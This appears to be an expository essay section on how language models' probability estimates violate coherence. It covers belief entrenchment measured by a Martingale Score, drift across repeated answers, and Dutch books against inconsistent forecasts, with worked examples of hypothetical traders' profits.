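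Halpern and Pass point out that decisions that look inconsistent may be consistent once we account for the effort of computation. This is compatible with Christensen's account, which describes an ideal. A reasoner's prices can contain a mistake even if finding it would take more effort than it is worth.

The reasoner that priced the claims A, B and C about a remainder at 0.3, 0.4 and 0.5 stood to lose 0.20 to anyone who noticed how the claims were related. Suppose that checking the prices costs 0.05 and that its only benefit is avoiding this loss. If an opponent could make the three trades only once, the check is worthwhile only if the chance of meeting one is above one in four. If the opponent could make them a thousand times, a chance above one in 4,000 is enough. The chance may also depend on the prices, since people have a reason to seek out a reasoner that publishes a mistake they can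 profit from.

Mistakes can also waste resources when there is no opponent. A delivery robot wastes fuel if it sets off north after a short search, then turns back south after a longer one. If it does this on every trip, a trader could profit from the pattern, and the robot would save fuel by learning it. This is a good reason to study hypothetical traders, but not every trader's profit corresponds to a loss for the robot. The opponent that bought from one copy of the agent and sold to the other made 0.69 only because both copies were willing to trade.

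## Tests of belief change in language models

When a language model writes out its reasoning before answering, the text records how its beliefs changed. Researchers can check whether the changes follow a pattern that a trader could have exploited. They can also ask a model for the probabilities of many related claims and calculate how much an opponent could have won by betting at those probabilities. None of the studies involves real trades, so the profits are hypothetical.

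### Whether a starting price predicts the change

He, Shirado and colleagues (2025), in *Martingale Score*, ask whether a model's opinion before it reasons predicts which way the reasoning will move it. If the opinion has the martingale property, the average change is zero whatever the starting point. They fit a straight line over many questions by least squares,

P_later − P_start = β + M × P_start + error,

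and call the slope M the Martingale Score. With a score of 0.1, the expected change for a claim that starts at 0.9 is 0.08 higher than for one that starts at 0.1. He and colleagues call a positive score belief entrenchment, because high probabilities tend to rise relative to low ones.

The experiments covered six models, including OpenAI's GPT-4o and DeepSeek R1, and three kinds of question. The first came from the forecasting sites Metaculus and Polymarket, and the second from r/ChangeMyView, a forum where people post opinions for others to argue against. In the third, the model decided whether a machine learning conference should accept a paper, given its abstract and reviews. The models either reasoned step by step or debated a copy of themselves. In some runs, the model was instructed to argue only for its existing belief, and in others to consider that it might be wrong.

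The table gives the average score over the six models when they reasoned step by step.

| Instruction | Forecasting | r/ChangeMyView | Paper decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.031 | 0.100 | 0.086 |
| Consider being wrong | 0.018 | 0.095 | 0.087 |
| Argue for existing belief | 0.062 | 0.112 | −0.002 |

Of the 54 scores behind these averages, 51 are positive. The three negative scores come from paper decisions where the model had to argue for its existing belief. They cancel three positive scores, so the average there is −0.002 even though an opponent could predict the changes for each model separately. He and colleagues report an overall average of 0.086 for paper decisions, which matches the average of the absolute scores. The average of the signed scores is 0.057.

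None of the 18 debate scores in forecasting differed significantly from zero, but 11 of the 18 in paper decisions did. The highest score in the study, 0.25, was in paper decisions and came from Meta's Llama 4 Maverick when it debated itself and was instructed to consider that it might be wrong.

He and colleagues measure accuracy with the Brier score, the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome (1 or 0). Lower is better, and someone who always says 0.5 scores 0.25. Set-ups with larger Martingale Scores tended to be less accurate. When models reasoned step by step about forecasts, the Brier score rose from slightly below 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0 to above 0.25 at a Martingale Score of 0.04. He and colleagues call this link causal because it remains after they control for the model, the instruction and the type of question. I would treat it as a correlation,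 because something else about a set-up could worsen both scores. They say they did not establish the link for paper acceptance decisions, perhaps because those decisions are themselves noisy.

A more serious problem for a trader is that the probabilities came from a judge, a separate copy of GPT-4o, rather than from the models being tested. The judge read each chain of reasoning and gave its own probability after every step. Its probabilities correlated well with those of two human raters (0.88 and 0.72), but an opponent could trade on the pattern only against a system that quoted them. If one-sided arguments sway the judge, some of the measured entrenchment is the judge's rather than the models'. The models tested are also old. DeepSeek R1, a model trained specifically to reason, showed significantly less entrenchment than the others, but He and colleagues did not study such models systematically.

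### What a slope is worth

The slope alone doesn't give the expected gain on a particular claim, because that also depends on β, which He and colleagues don't report. An opponent can avoid this problem by trading in many claims at once. Let m be the average starting price. Before the model takes a reasoning step, the opponent buys P_start − m shares of each claim, or sells if this number is negative. After the step, it reverses every trade. Its total gain is

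sum of (P_start − m) × (P_later − P_start) = M × sum of (P_start − m)².

This is the least-squares formula for the slope, rearranged, so it holds exactly for the questions used to measure M, even if the true relationship isn't a straight line. β cancels because the opponent buys as many shares as it sells.

Suppose half the claims start at 0.9 and half at 0.1. The opponent buys 0.4 shares of each claim that starts at 0.9, sells 0.4 shares of each that starts at 0.1, and gains 0.4 × M per share. The table uses He and colleagues' averages for step-by-step reasoning and subtracts a fee of 0.01 on each purchase and each sale.

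| Questions | M | Gain per share | Gain after fees |
|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 0.015 | −0.005 |
| Paper decisions | 0.086 | 0.034 | 0.014 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 0.041 | 0.021 |

The figure for paper decisions assumes that the opponent knows which set-ups have negative scores and reverses its trades in those. Having the model buy at 0.01 below its estimate and sell at 0.01 above it would have the same effect as the fee.

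The scores are for a single reasoning step, so an opponent that waits for several steps may gain more and still pay the fee only once. Suppose that M stays at 0.037 and that the model's price doesn't change on average when it starts at 0.5. A claim that starts at 0.7 then has an expected price of

0.5 + 0.2 × 1.037^10 ≈ 0.79

after ten steps, a gain of about 0.09 before fees. The slope can't stay the same forever, though. A claim that started at 0.9 would have an expected price above 1 after seven steps.

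The opponent also needs the model to trade twice. If the model sells a share and then doesn't buy it back, the opponent has to hold the share until the question is settled, which may never happen for an opinion from r/ChangeMyView. The opponent's gain then depends on whether the claim is true, not on the model's later price. If claims that the model prices at 0.9 come true 90% of the time, the opponent makes nothing on average.

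Even if the model always trades, its opponent gains only on average. If the change in a single step has a standard deviation of 0.1, an opponent that expects to gain 0.015 per share would need about 180 independent trades before its expected profit was twice the standard deviation of its total profit.

Randomness also affects the score itself. If the starting price is too high by chance, the next one will probably be lower, which makes the slope look smaller. Suppose the true starting prices have a standard deviation of 0.3 and each reading has a random error with a standard deviation of 0.05. A true slope of 0.066 would then appear as 0.037.

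A reasoner with a score of zero can still be exploited. If thinking raised every price by 0.1, M would be 0 and β would be 0.1, and an opponent could gain 0.1 on every share it bought.

### Drift as a model reads its own answers

In 2024, Falck, Wang and Holmes reported that language models violated the martingale property in artificial tasks such as generating random numbers. In *From Drift to Coherence*, Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) tested for the same violation in ordinary multiple-choice questions. They told a model to list 100 answers to one question, each drawn independently from its own probabilities. Since each answer was a single letter, they could read the model's exact probability for every option before it wrote each answer.

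Kim and colleagues measured drift in two small open models, Llama 3.1 8B and OLMo 3 7B, on 50 questions from three benchmarks. The average probabilities shifted markedly over roughly the first five answers and then settled. They show the size of the drift only in graphs, but their accuracy figures give some idea of its effect. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, Llama was right 78% of the time when asked once and 50% when they used the most common answer from its lists. Part of this difference may come from the much longer instructions for writing a list.

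One remedy is to ask the question a few times in separate conversations and put the answers into the prompt before the model begins its list. With five such answers, drift fell and Llama's accuracy returned to 78%. Kim and colleagues also trained the models so that their prediction for the next answer would match their average prediction for answers up to five places later. This reduced drift further for both models on all three benchmarks.

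The trained Llama, with five answers in its prompt, scored 77% on CommonsenseQA. Its calibration error, the average gap between its confidence and how often it was right, was 0.067, compared with 0.107 for the original model asked once. Less drift didn't always bring better calibration. For OLMo on a short version of the general knowledge test MMLU, the calibration error rose from 0.094 for the original lists to 0.140 after training with one answer in the prompt.

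The measure of drift translates directly into money. For each option, Kim and colleagues take the absolute difference between its present probability and its expected later probability, and add these up. An opponent that buys one share of every option due to rise, and sells one share of every option due to fall, expects to gain exactly this sum. Suppose four options cost 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1, and their expected later prices are 0.5, 0.3, 0.15 and 0.05. The opponent buys the first and sells the last two, for an expected gain of

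0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2.

An exploiter can run its own copy of the model many times, as Kim and colleagues did, to find out which way the prices will go. The drift ends after a few answers, so this works only once per conversation, but a new conversation resets the model.

Removing the drift wouldn't protect a model from an opponent that writes the conversation. A model might price option A at 0.5, raise the price to 0.6 if the first answer on the list is A, and lower it to 0.4 if that answer is B. If the model writes A half the time, its expected price stays at 0.5, so it passes the test. But many services let users supply the earlier part of a conversation. An opponent can start one conversation with "A" and another with "B", buy a share in A from the model for 0.4 in the second, and sell it back for 0.6 in the first. Kim and colleagues tested only histories that the model was likely to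 write itself.

### Guaranteed profit from inconsistent forecasts

Predictable drift pays only on average, whereas inconsistent forecasts can allow a Dutch book. Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024), in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*, measured how much such a book would earn if a model's forecasts were the opening prices of Hanson's market maker, with b = 1. If a claim costs p and its negation costs q, the largest guaranteed profit is

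−2 log(√(p(1 − q)) + √((1 − p)q)).

At prices of 0.5 and 0.6, this comes to about 0.01, compared with 0.10 on every pair at fixed prices.

Paleka and colleagues tested whether language models' forecasts followed ten rules of probability, using questions from forecasting sites and news articles. They counted a profit of 0.01 or more as a failure. OpenAI's o1-mini, then one of the best reasoning models, failed the rule for negations on 58% of the question pairs from forecasting sites. It failed conservation of expected evidence, the rule that Demski tried to derive for logical uncertainty, on 47% of question sets.

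Failures of some rules indicated inaccurate forecasts better than failures of others did. Across forecasters, the size of the failures on conditional probabilities correlated at 0.92 with the Brier score on questions from forecasting sites. For negations, the correlation was 0.60 on those questions and −0.36 on questions from news articles.

The researchers also tried to correct GPT-4o mini's inconsistent forecasts by asking it related questions and replacing its forecasts with consistent ones. The new forecasts were more consistent on the rules used for the correction, but they weren't reliably more consistent on other rules or more accurate.

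Andrews and Sarkar (2026), in *Dutch Books for Language Models*, check all the rules at once on newer models. They gave 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock. They asked for the probability of each of 14 claims about the next day's return, one claim per conversation. They repeated this for 100 combinations of stock and date.

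In one case, a model assigned a probability of 0.4000 to a small fall in a stock's price, 0.3833 to a small rise, and 0.8167 to "a small fall or a small rise". An opponent can buy a third of a share in each of the first two claims, sell a third of a share in the last, and gain 0.011 whatever the stock does. Andrews and Sarkar use linear programming to find the set of bets with the largest guaranteed profit per share traded.

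This profit averaged 0.002 for the open model GPT-OSS-120B, the lowest of the 15 models, and 0.199 for Mistral Small 3.2, the highest. Accuracy varied much less, with Brier scores from 0.197 to 0.216, but the more coherent models also tended to be more accurate.

A fee of 0.002 per share would therefore cancel the average profit against GPT-OSS-120B. Andrews and Sarkar also prove that the guaranteed profit equals the smallest distance d such that moving each price by at most d can make the whole list coherent. The model would need a margin of this size on each side of its prices to prevent a Dutch book. A margin set at the average would still be too small on many days. GPT-OSS-120B needed at least 0.01 in 6 of the 100 cases.

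These profits came mostly from stable answers. GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer in all five runs 95% of the time, so averaging runs removed little of the incoherence. An opponent that finds a Dutch book against such a model can expect the same prices when it asks again. If the answers were more random, an opponent could also profit from differences between runs. If prices were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.05, two independent quotes for one claim would differ by about 0.056 on average.

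### Asking the same question differently

When Andrews and Sarkar put all 14 claims in one question, the profit an opponent could guarantee against GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero. Asking about a claim together with its negation also reduced the profit, while asking about pairs of less logically connected claims increased it. A model that sees related claims together can make its answers consistent, so an opponent would ask about them separately.

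Irrelevant remarks made the same model less coherent, in some cases by a factor of about ten. One of the most damaging was the user's note that "my gut says the probability is around 70%", but even a remark about having had coffee that morning had a significant effect. Andrews and Sarkar calculated the profit an opponent could make from answers that all followed the same remark. An opponent could also ask about one claim after two different remarks and trade on any difference between the answers.

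In *Understanding as No-Arbitrage*, Dragonevskiy (2026) measures profits of this kind by asking small models (1.5 to 7 billion parameters) about the same claim in different formats. Bets across formats or on negations earned up to 0.15 per share traded, even though prices within a single format were close to coherent.

He argues that ordinary training can cause this problem even if it works perfectly. Suppose two authors each wrote half of the training text. The first always asserts a claim and the second always denies it, and the first wrote 70% of the formal text and 30% of the casual text. A model that predicts this text perfectly will give the claim a probability of 0.7 in a formal conversation and 0.3 in a casual one. An opponent can buy a share for 0.3 in the casual conversation, sell it for 0.7 in the formal one, and keep 0.4. The model has correctly learned that style is evidence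 about the author. But a user who chooses a style gives no evidence about the claim, and the model won't learn this from more text of the same kind.

Dragonevskiy then trained models against a simulated trader. This cut the trader's guaranteed profit on negations about 100-fold, but half of the runs ended with uninformative answers. Adding a penalty for poor calibration fixed this without reducing accuracy. At 7 billion parameters, however, the most coherent prices were often held with near-total confidence, so part of the coherence came from overconfidence rather than better calibration.

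Existing measurements provide less evidence about an opponent that controls the order of questions or the thinking time. Andrews and Sarkar shuffled the claims whenever they listed several together, which averages out any effect of order. They also left each model at its default reasoning setting. He et al. followed the steps of a complete chain of reasoning but did not stop the model early and ask it for a price.

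A direct test would be to ask a model for the price of one claim in many fresh conversations, using several reasoning budgets and orders of the surrounding questions. Each version would need repeated runs because, with the standard deviation of 0.05 used above, a single short run and a single long run would often differ by 0.05 or more even if the extra reasoning had no effect on the average price.
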